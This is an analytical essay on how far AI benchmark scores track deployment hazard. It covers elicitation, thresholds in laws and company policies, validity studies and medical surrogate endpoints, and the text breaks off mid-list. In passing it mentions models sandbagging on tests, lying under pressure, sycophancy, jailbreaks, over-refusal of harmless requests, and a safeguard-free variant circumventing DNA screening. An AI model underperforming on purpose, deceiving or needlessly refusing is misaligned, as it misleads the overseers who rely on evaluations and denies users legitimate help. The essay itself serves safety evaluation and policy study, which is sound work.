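# When benchmark scores can stand in for deployment hazard, and when to retire them

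## What does a benchmark score measure, and what is a deployment hazard?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Its scores let people compare AI models, and computer scientists have long used them to decide which system performs best. Developers and governments now also use them to assess safety. A high score on questions about viruses, or on exercises in breaking into computers, can delay a model's release or oblige its developer to add safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that companies and governments partly rely on these tests for highly consequential release decisions.

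Those decisions are about harm, and no benchmark measures harm directly. The terms for describing this gap come mostly from safety engineering. A hazard is anything with the potential to cause harm. Exposure is contact with the hazard. It covers how many people can reach a system, how often one of them wants something harmful from it, and who could be hurt. A deployment hazard is the potential of a released system to cause harm, given its actual users, access terms and safeguards. Risk also includes how likely the harm is and how large it would be.

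Capability lies between the score and the hazard, and means what a model can do with good prompting, the right tools and a full attempt. A proxy is a quantity that stands in for the hazard because it correlates with it and is easier to measure. Benchmark scores, refusal rates and training compute are all proxies.

A model that scores higher on capability benchmarks can also be more hazardous. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-5. GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable, but a safety assessor may judge it less safe because it could help with weapon design and GPT-2 could not.

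### From score to harm

Four steps separate a score from an injury, and each one rests on an assumption.

1. **From score to capability.** The questions sample the skill that matters, and the model's answers reflect that skill.
2. **From capability to achievement.** A person, or an AI agent acting by itself, can turn the model's output into a result in the world.
3. **From achievement to attempt.** Somebody with access wants to do harm, tries, and gets past the safeguards.
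4. **From attempt to harm.** The attempt works, and nothing further along stops it or limits the damage.

The Virology Capabilities Test is a good example because it is about as hard and practical as a written test gets. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio built it from questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments, many with images. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-fields. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% when SecureBio tested a pre-release version in April 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited group of organisations that June, scored about 54%. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* places it above every human expert who took the test.

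So the model answers written virology questions better than virologists do, while still getting nearly half of them wrong. A capability for dangerous virology can only be inferred from this result, because the test covers methods with dual-use potential, meaning that they serve both legitimate and harmful work, and SecureBio deliberately left out overtly hazardous material. Scores reported under the same test name can also cover different sets of questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for the text-only questions and warns against reading them as results for the whole benchmark, since 172 of 279 questions need images. (SecureBio's own count for the full test is 322.) *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) draws the general lesson that a benchmark usually mixes different kinds of task, so its average can hide several patterns of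 behaviour. On that view, a capability is a stable pattern over a group of similar tasks, which the headline number is too coarse to show.

Even if the inference holds, a person still has to do the work. Ho and Berg give the sceptics' two main objections: written questions do not test the manual skill that comes only with practice, and virus work needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. They think sceptics somewhat overstate the first objection, and they note a possible reply to the second, that quite a lot of people already have such access. After working with GPT-5.6 Sol by hand, SecureBio's own biologists judged that it gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks but that human input remained necessary, which is little evidence about novices. Uplift is the difference between what people manage with an AI system and what they manage without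 it. Measuring it takes an experiment with human participants, and researchers have since run such trials in laboratories. In *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) describe SecureBio's work as moving from asking "does the model know biology" towards asking whether a model meaningfully expands harmful capabilities.

A benchmark score also leaves out who is using the model and what obstacles they face. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's content filters switched off, which is appropriate for measuring capability but doesn't show how the product behaves. It also tested a "railfree" variant that lacks the learned habit of refusing. One task was to design genetic sequences that evade the screening software used by companies that sell synthetic DNA. The railfree variant found a known way around one commercial screening algorithm in the large majority of attempts. The version with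 safeguards refused the task outright, so the two variants pose very different hazards even though they presumably have much the same knowledge.

Refusals also don't block every dangerous request. In a separate test of its safeguards after release, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts, compared with over 90% for the best systems. SecureBio's experts could sometimes weaken GPT-5.5's refusals by making a request sound benign, and they did not systematically test how well its safeguards resist a determined user.

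Some benchmarks do try to score harmfulness itself. *SciHazard* (2026) rates a model's response to a dangerous scientific question with the formula

S = H × R × (E + N) / 8

where H is the severity of the question from 1 to 5, R is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it does not, and E and N rate from 1 to 4 how executable the answer is and how much risk it newly adds. A fully usable and novel answer to the gravest kind of question scores 5, and a refusal scores 0. This is a clear advance on counting right answers. But the formula has no term for the person asking, so a virologist with a laboratory and a bored teenager produce the same number.

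A virology score doesn't measure the last step, from attempt to harm. Whether an attack would succeed, and how many people it would hurt, depends on the pathogen, the attacker's competence and the public-health response. SecureBio judged that the screening trick the railfree model found would be inconvenient for a malicious actor to carry out.

Yu and colleagues call this a "proxy-of-a-proxy". Benchmark designers turn an abstract idea such as safety into a set of test scenarios, then reduce the model's behaviour in those scenarios to a number. Each step loses something. In their review, 68% of the benchmarks use isolated single-turn exchanges, which is not how most people use these systems.

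### Elicitation, and why a score is usually a floor

Elicitation is the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's full capability, through prompts, tools, extra training and computing time. A score is hard to interpret without a description of the elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about capability that leaves out the elicitation is really a claim about one testing configuration. The paper cites 2024 work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which differences in elicitation changed results on some agentic tasks much more than differences between model versions did.

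Testers must decide how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) to allow before they stop a run. In its hacking exercises, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) allows up to 2.5 million tokens per run on the easier tasks and up to 50 million on the harder ones. A model that fails within the smaller limit might have succeeded within the larger one.

This is why a score usually gives a lower bound on capability: a model that fails a problem might have solved it with a better prompt or tool. After release, outsiders can also keep trying methods that the developer never thought of. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore argues that developers should publish capability results as lower bounds and disclose the elicitation conditions, and that independent parties need the resources to run the tests a developer cannot. Models can also perform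 worse on a test than they do elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments.

Refusals produce the same effect more innocently. On SecureBio's test about high-concern human pathogens, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions. Count each refusal as a wrong answer and its score cannot reach 10%. Yet on the questions it did answer, it did better than GPT-5.5. (Perhaps those were the easier ones, which is a reason not to trust the corrected figure too far either.)

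Scores can also be too high. Bengio and colleagues note that multiple-choice formats let models find correct answers by shortcuts, and that the training data may have included the test questions. In those cases the score still accurately records how the model did on those items, but it overstates the skill the benchmark is named for.

### Four jobs for a proxy

How much these gaps matter depends on how a rule uses the score. Four uses are common, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest.

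A benchmark score can be used to trigger closer study of a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that uses "indicative thresholds", which are performance levels, fixed in advance, that signal that a model may have reached a dangerous capability. For this purpose, it is enough that dangerous models tend to score high. If the threshold is low, harmless models will cross it too, and evaluators will spend some time on them. A crude test can therefore work reasonably well. The danger is that nobody examines the models below the threshold, which turns the trigger into a test for ruling danger out.

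**Ruling a capability out.** A tendency for low scores to go with low hazard is not enough to rule a capability out, because even one dangerous model with a low score would be wrongly cleared. The test must measure a skill that an attacker cannot do without, and the elicitation must be strong enough that a low score means the model lacks that skill. Ho and Berg think biology benchmarks come fairly close in one direction: a poor result is a good sign that a model adds little biological risk, while a good result is "highly ambiguous". A model that cannot answer textbook questions will probably not guide anyone through a hard experiment, but one that can answer them may or may not.

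When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stricter protections meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. It had not shown that the model could do so, but it said that "clearly ruling out" the risk was no longer possible. Good results on tests of a model's conduct don't clearly rule out risk either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says in its alignment section that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

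**Ranking models.** To rule out a capability, only low scores need to be trustworthy. To show which of two models is more hazardous, scores must order them correctly anywhere in the range, including the upper part, where Ho and Berg find the meaning unclear. Testers also need to have elicited both models' capabilities equally well. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.5 change places on the pathogen test depending on how testers treat refusals. Models with similar scores can also differ in hazard. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, though their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. Such mistakes are tolerable in a loose ranking used only to decide which model to test first, but not in one used to decide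 which model to release.

**Estimating the size of a risk.** Ranking systems by risk doesn't show how much their risks differ. Weighing a risk against a benefit requires knowing whether a ten-point rise in the score means slightly more danger or ten times as much, and almost no safety benchmark can show this. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and just 14 of those give a principled justification for the levels. They note that halving a toxicity score need not halve anyone's exposure to harm.

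An estimate also needs facts from outside the test. Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the model gives 20 harmful answers per million requests. If one in ten thousand is harmful, it gives 2. The frequency of harm differs tenfold with the same benchmark result, even before accounting for severity. Yu and colleagues add severity data to a similar calculation and estimate an expected liability on the order of $10,000 a year for a medium-sized platform. They present this as an order-of-magnitude exercise, which seems right. The method suits frequent, modest harms, but not rare catastrophes, because nobody has the frequency data it would need.

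### Missed hazards and false alarms

A proxy can pass a system that goes on to cause serious harm, or flag one that would have hurt nobody. A false alarm wastes money and time and keeps a useful tool from legitimate researchers, but the developer can usually lift the restriction once it has better evidence. A missed hazard may cause irreversible harm. One developer's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numerical parameters that anyone can then copy and run), it also cannot recall them.

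The threshold for restricting a model should depend on how much harm each mistake does. Let p be the probability, given the test results, that the model is dangerous. Let M be the harm from missing the hazard and F the harm from a false alarm. Restricting the model makes sense when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, that is, when p is greater than F / (F + M). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 99 times as harmful, the threshold is 1%, and a developer should restrict even a model that is 98% likely to be harmless. This calculation assumes that the restriction works and that somebody can put figures on M and F, which is a lot to assume for a biological attack.

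Caution also has drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed, while those who act early may entrench measures that do not work. If M is very large, almost any doubt justifies a restriction, and a benchmark serves no purpose once every model is restricted. The inequality is also much weaker for small, reversible harms. A chatbot that occasionally gives a rude answer does not call for a 1% threshold, and a developer that applied one would mostly refuse people with ordinary questions.

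## Where do safety rules already rely on scores and other proxies?

Most rules that rely on a proxy use it to decide which models to examine more closely, which is the least demanding of the four uses. For this purpose, legislators have mostly chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

### Compute as a first filter

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts by default as posing "systemic risk". Its provider must then evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025.

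By a standard rule of thumb, training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Training it on two trillion more tokens would put it over the threshold, but it would probably be about as dangerous as before.

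The Act allows for such cases by letting a provider above the line argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and by letting the European Commission designate a model below the line using the criteria in Annex XIII. Some criteria cover the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy and the tools it can use. Others cover its reach, which counts as high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Reach is a measure of exposure, which few AI rules include.

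California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a higher compute threshold of 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. It has no equivalent of Annex XIII, so a model below the threshold is outside the law however well it scores. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute threshold. In California, a developer above the compute threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, explaining the thresholds the developer itself chose for judging whether a model has dangerous capabilities.

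In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) favor training compute as an initial filter because developers can measure it easily and forecast it before they have a finished model to test. They still call it "a very imperfect proxy for risk". Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, and more capable models tend to be riskier, but both relationships are loose. They would therefore use compute to pick models for scrutiny and some precautionary measures, but never to decide whether a release may go ahead. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used a threshold of 10^26 operations in much the same way. Developers above it had to notify the government and report the results of their safety tests.

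### A classified benchmark in the United States

When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, regulators had not yet adopted capability thresholds. The US government has since ordered one for cyber offence. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. The order also required them to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.

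The consequences of crossing the threshold are fairly mild. Participating developers can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They also work with the government to choose which partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get early access to strengthen their defences. The order explicitly creates no mandatory licence. On paper, a false alarm delays a participating developer by about a month, which is tolerable given that nobody has publicly validated the score.

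The deadline was 1 August. Two days later, an official confirmed that the administration had finalised the framework but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration classified the benchmarks and thresholds. The framework itself is unclassified, but the administration did not publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

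The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists which models the framework covers and who has access to it as open questions, and calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system despite its voluntary form. The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies participate, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

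There are good reasons to keep a cyber benchmark secret. Even a critic, Hickok (2026), grants in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. It also keeps developers from training models on the questions. Public tests were already inadequate by then. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reports one security entrepreneur's claim that his company's AI agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

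The drawback is that outsiders cannot check the threshold. Hickok points out that smaller companies and academic researchers cannot learn what it is, how officials set it or how consistently they apply it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu adds that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Liu proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors, since they already have secure facilities and suitable staff and don't depend on money from AI developers. This would take extra time and leave the public no better informed, but it would provide a second opinion on whether the benchmark measures what the NSA thinks it does.

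### Scores that clear a model

Rules that use a low score to excuse a model from further study are asking more of the benchmark. The clearest example is METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy that developers behind the leading companies can adapt. It lets a developer treat its model as safe to release, at least as far as catastrophic risk is concerned, if three conditions hold:

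- the model scores below set levels on every listed test of general ability, such as mathematics and programming;
- it scores below set levels on every listed test related to a hazard, such as biology or hacking;
- the developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

If any of these fails, the developer must begin much more intensive evaluations.

METR's template leaves the threshold scores blank for each developer to fill in, but provides reference scores. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, human experts score 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and its older GPT-4o 57.4%. On BioLP-Bench, another test of laboratory protocols, the average expert scores 38.4%, o1 33% and GPT-4o 20%. The hazard thresholds should be well below the scores of both the experts and these models. The template describes simple benchmarks as "only an approximate proxy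 for risky capabilities" and uses this margin to compensate.

The margin has a lot to make up for, because the two stages differ in elicitation. In the cheap first stage, developers may use aids such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the most common of several answers. In the intensive stage, they must try as hard as an attacker who has stolen the model, which could include fine-tuning it to attempt harmful tasks and connecting it to the best available tools. So METR's template saves the strongest elicitation mainly for models that have already failed the easy test. (Tests of AI agents are an exception, since the template asks for real elicitation effort there from the start.)

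Let T be the threshold score, G the most that better elicitation could add to a model's score, and D the lowest score a dangerous model could get with full elicitation. Clearing every model below T is safe only if T + G is no greater than D. A developer can choose T, but someone has to estimate G and D, and the template includes neither estimate. This matters a great deal for a model just below the threshold, though it may not matter much for one far behind the frontier.

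Some companies have put such numbers into their own policies. Magic, a start-up that builds AI programmers, committed in 2024 to running a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations once its models passed 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. METR's template gives a reference score of 48.8% on LiveCodeBench for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Magic's trigger was close to what a good public model could already do that year. That was a reasonable point to start testing, but Magic was using the score to decide when to look for dangerous capabilities in general, and a programming score is weak evidence of what a model can do in biology.

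xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went further in the risk management framework it published in August 2025. There the scores are criteria for release. The company aims for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biological and chemical weapons, and to lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Both figures describe a model's conduct, so a very capable model can meet them.

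The 1-in-20 limit may not stop a persistent user. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and the model may refuse the worst queries every time, but an average over a set of queries cannot show whether it does. A model that lies 49% of the time would meet the honesty limit, so it is hard to think of a hazard that the limit rules out.

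### Capabilities as thresholds, scores as evidence

According to Koessler and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all written policies by 2024 that define the threshold as something a model can do, and use evaluations to judge whether it can do it. The companies have since revised these policies but kept that form. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The definition doesn't include a score. OpenAI's staff decide whether a model meets it by considering benchmark results, expert judgement and any trials with human participants.

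An advantage of this over Magic's approach is that the company can replace a test that has become too easy without changing the threshold. It can also consider evidence that has no standard format, such as biologists' impressions after a week of working with the model. The drawback is that the company has more discretion. Outsiders can't check whether a model's help to novices is "meaningful" as easily as they can check whether it scored 50% on LiveCodeBench, and the people making that judgement work for a company that wants to release the model.

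METR's template suggests a way to keep the capability definition while limiting the discretion. Developers would publish two scores for each dangerous capability. One is an early-warning score, below which the developer is confident that the model lacks the capability. The other is the developer's best estimate of how a model with the capability would score. Results between the two require judgement, and anyone can see how wide that range is. Publishing both scores also makes the developer's reasoning easier to criticise. If a model passes the second score and the developer still denies that it is dangerous, the developer needs to explain why.

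### Comparing a new model with an old one

Few rules rank models openly, but several do so to save work. METR's template lets a developer argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability because its general abilities are weaker than those of a model that evaluators have already studied. It also requires another intensive evaluation after six months, or sooner if a model has at least four times the effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in method) of the last one evaluated.

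The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 as a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, contains a similar shortcut. A company that signs the code can do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The company must also not foresee any materially different route to harm or know of any other difference between the models that would raise the risk.

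Those further conditions matter because comparing scores alone would miss a case like the warm-sounding chatbots. Even with the conditions, the shortcut relies on the assessment of the older model, and any mistake in that assessment carries over to every model the company clears by comparison.

### From capability to risk

For models that don't qualify for a shortcut, the Code of Practice treats benchmark results as one input to a broader risk assessment. Companies must first write scenarios of how each systemic risk could come about, covering at least chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They then gather evidence from outside the model, such as data on past incidents and interviews with experts, and evaluate the model itself. They must use both kinds of evidence to model how the system could lead to harm, and to estimate how likely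 the harm is and how severe it would be. The estimate can be a number, a range or a verbal category.

The Code requires companies to define risk tiers in terms of capabilities and allows them to add risk estimates, but it does not require a limit on risk itself. Koessler and colleagues recommended a similar approach a year earlier, and theirs is the best-developed argument for combining several kinds of threshold.

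They reason that compute is easy to measure but is a weak indicator of harm. Society cares about risk, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI. Capability is easier to measure than risk and a better indicator of harm than compute. They conclude that compute should be used to select the models worth examining, capability to trigger additional safeguards, and a limit on acceptable risk to help decide where to set the capability threshold.

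That last task has three steps. A company or regulator first sets a limit on risk, for instance that a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. It then identifies how a model's capabilities could lead to that harm, starting with a few important scenarios because it can't cover them all. Finally, it uses those scenarios to work out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit without safeguards. Such limits can be precise. Under British nuclear regulation, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

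Koessler and colleagues think that stating a limit gives biology and cyber a common unit, so that a company doesn't unknowingly tolerate ten times more danger in one than in the other. They think it also makes it harder for the company to decide, after seeing the results, that whatever risk it found is acceptable. In 2024 they thought companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to disaster and neglected how likely that was, which can make thresholds too strict when other obstacles stand in an attacker's way.

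They also raise serious objections to their own proposal. Estimates of AI risk are very uncertain, and a company facing a strict limit has an incentive to produce low ones. Someone must also decide how to weigh harms against benefits, which they think is ultimately a matter for regulators. They therefore want risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve. This seems right for now, though it means that decisions depend least on the most relevant quantity, the estimated risk.

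Another weakness of layering is that later layers never examine the models an earlier one screens out. Suppose a compute filter picks out 90% of dangerous models, and capability tests then catch 90% of those. The filter saves effort, but together they catch only 81%, fewer than the tests would catch if evaluators tested every model. The EU can partly remedy this by designating models below its compute threshold. The definitions in California and New York include no comparable power.

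### What experts agree and disagree about

In autumn 2024, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford researchers surveyed experts on many of these ideas. They invited 379 experts, 166 of whom took part, and asked how much they agreed with 98 statements on a scale from −2 to 2 (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). A separate public consultation drew 45 participants.

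The respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (an average of 1.56), and almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They firmly rejected leaving the task to AI companies alone (−1.43) and leaned against leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). They wanted several types of threshold for different purposes, and widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable. The American threshold is hard for outsiders to verify because it is classified, so it does badly on the criterion they supported most.

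Survey answers varied most on the statement that some thresholds should use training compute. Supporters in the public consultation liked that compute is a number regulators can apply before a developer builds or releases a model. Critics replied that developers can game it, and that more efficient training methods soon make any fixed number out of date.

The split partly followed employment. Respondents outside the private sector tended to support using compute to identify models for further scrutiny (0.79), as the European and American laws do, while those inside it leaned slightly against (−0.17). The two groups differed similarly on whether capability thresholds should rest on risk thresholds (0.70 against −0.08), which is the central idea of the proposal by Koessler and colleagues. Companies would bear the costs of both policies, so self-interest may explain the difference. They may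 also know better how loosely compute tracks capability. The survey can't separate these explanations, and only about a fifth of respondents who gave their sector worked in private companies.

The agreement on layering also deserves some caution. Jonas Schuett helped write both the survey and the earlier paper that argues for layered thresholds. The questionnaire never asked directly whether thresholds are a suitable tool, which Schuett and colleagues acknowledge may have made them look desirable. The laws use numerical thresholds, but the experts were less committed to them. When asked whether thresholds should be quantitative or at least expressed as numerical ranges, 32% neither agreed nor disagreed, the highest neutral share for any statement.

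## What would show that a proxy is valid?

Laws and company policies that act on benchmark scores all depend on the assumption that those scores track danger. A test is valid when evidence supports the use people make of it, so one benchmark can be valid for some purposes and invalid for others. Using a benchmark to choose models for closer study requires less evidence than using it to clear them. A company that wants credit for making its model safer must also show that whatever changed the score changed the danger too.

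### Construct, discriminant and predictive validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 110 critical studies, describes an AI system that detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. Most of the X-rays of collapsed lungs also showed a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition, and the system had learned to spot the drain. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. Patients with a drain have usually been diagnosed already, so the test score was a poor guide to how well the system would work for undiagnosed patients, who most needed it.

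A psychologist with a new anxiety questionnaire can compare it with an older, validated one. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI researchers seldom have a validated benchmark to compare with. They can still check whether two tests of honesty rank models in a similar order, which is called convergent validity, and whether a test of honesty ranks them differently from a test of mathematics, which is called discriminant validity. If the honesty and mathematics tests produce the same ranking, the honesty test is probably measuring something that helps with both.

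Predictive validity is the degree to which test results forecast the real outcome. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 test in which two critics of benchmarks gave GPT-4 easy problems from a programming-contest website. It regularly solved problems posted before 5 September 2021 but none posted later, probably because it had memorised the older ones. Its score on the old problems therefore did not predict how it would do on new ones.

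Safety benchmarks are meant to predict harm, which is hard to observe, so researchers usually predict something else instead. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) built a statistical model that separates a language model's size from its capabilities. It predicted scores on held-out tasks more accurately than existing methods did. But this is still predicting one set of test scores from another, and a regulator would need to know how either set relates to harm.

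### Safety scores that mostly track capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), the best-known check of discriminant validity in AI safety, examines whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything besides how capable a model is. If they don't, a developer could train a bigger model and advertise the resulting rise in its safety scores as progress on safety.

They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary capability benchmarks and put every benchmark on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores along which the models differed most. This sum captured about 71% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks, and they used it as each model's capability score. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between each safety benchmark's scores and the capability scores, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly,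 0 means they have no relationship and −1 means one is the exact reverse of the other.

About half the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgement, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Both figures are higher than the average correlation among the capability benchmarks themselves, which was 0.68. On some other safety benchmarks, scores fell as capability rose. More capable models were more sycophantic, meaning that they more often repeated the answer the user seemed to want (a correlation of −0.67). There was also a weak tendency for more capable models to be less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards.

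A measure's formula can matter as much as its subject. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, correlated with accuracy at 0.96 because its formula also rewards correct answers. Another measure without that reward correlated at only 0.20. If a developer reported Brier scores for a series of ever larger models, the models could appear to be getting better at judging their own uncertainty when they were only getting more answers right.

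A low correlation with capability does not make a safety benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that scored models by coin toss would have a correlation near zero. If a benchmark measures dangerous knowledge, a high correlation is no reason to reject it. Scores on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for building weapons, had a correlation of 0.88 with general capability. (The paper reports this with a minus sign because it counts such knowledge as unsafe.) More capable models probably do know more dangerous biology, and a valid test should show this.

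WMDP added little to what people already knew. Its biology scores correlated with training compute at 0.91, so ranking those models by WMDP would have given nearly the same order as ranking them by compute. The test is worth running for exceptions, such as a small model trained on virology papers or a large one whose developer removed those papers from the training data. A correlation across 26 ordinary chat models provides almost no information about how well WMDP handles such cases.

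Desai and colleagues have since repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and analysed the 48 with usable rankings. They grouped the benchmarks by the property each was meant to measure and compared the rankings within and between groups. Rankings from capability benchmarks in the same group agreed fairly well. Rankings from benchmarks of refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection often disagreed with others in the same group, and some correlations were negative, meaning that models that did better on one benchmark tended to do worse on the other. The pattern held for models released before and after October 2024.

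Safety benchmarks can disagree without being badly made, because safety may consist of several things that have little to do with each other. But if two respectable tests of refusal rank models differently, a rule that requires "a high refusal score" will restrict different models depending on which test the regulator picks.

Benchmarks also tended to agree when they shared a scoring format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by another AI model. Format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as subject did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). A benchmark's score can also reflect something other than its intended subject. One question in BBQ, a widely used bias test, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may be prejudiced, or it may just reason badly. BBQ's accuracy score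 tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

OR-Bench measures over-refusal, the habit of turning down harmless requests, and its results fitted that label better than any capability label the researchers tried. Models that refused more dangerous requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a refusal score by itself doesn't show whether a model has good judgement or is just reluctant to answer.

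We still need to know what pattern of agreement to expect. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) proposes deriving it from a theory of how abilities relate, in which reasoning should correlate with working memory and have little to do with social intelligence. But the theory comes from research on people. If a language model scores very high on reasoning and low on working memory, the scores can't show whether the benchmark is faulty or the model's abilities relate differently from a person's.

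### What medicine learned from surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers have been testing proxies for much longer, because a trial that waits for patients to have strokes or die can take years. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, as blood pressure does for strokes. Surrogates make trials smaller, quicker and cheaper, but they have sometimes been badly wrong.

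The standard cautionary example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). After a heart attack, patients whose hearts produce many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, and doctors had drugs that suppressed those beats. The investigators enrolled 1,498 patients whose extra beats responded to one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, and randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. The treatment was therefore already known to improve the surrogate, extra beats, in the patients who took part.

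The investigators stopped this part of the trial early. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch. That is 8.3% against 3.5%, or roughly one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, caused two-thirds of the deaths.

The surrogate had looked good because patients with more extra beats died more often, which is a correlation across individuals. A doctor choosing a treatment needs a correlation across interventions, meaning that treatments that reduce extra beats more should also save more lives. *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) describes how statisticians estimate the two separately. The individual-level figure measures how well the surrogate predicts the outcome from patient to patient. The trial-level figure, with each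 trial as one data point, measures how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. According to guidance for NICE, the body that advises the British health service on which treatments to fund, the individual-level figure is not enough, especially if it comes from a single trial.

The theory began with the biostatistician Ross Prentice in 1989. He wanted a surrogate for which a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of a multiple sclerosis drug, lists the four checks that researchers usually derive from his work:

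1. The treatment affects the true outcome.
2. The treatment affects the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the true outcome are correlated.
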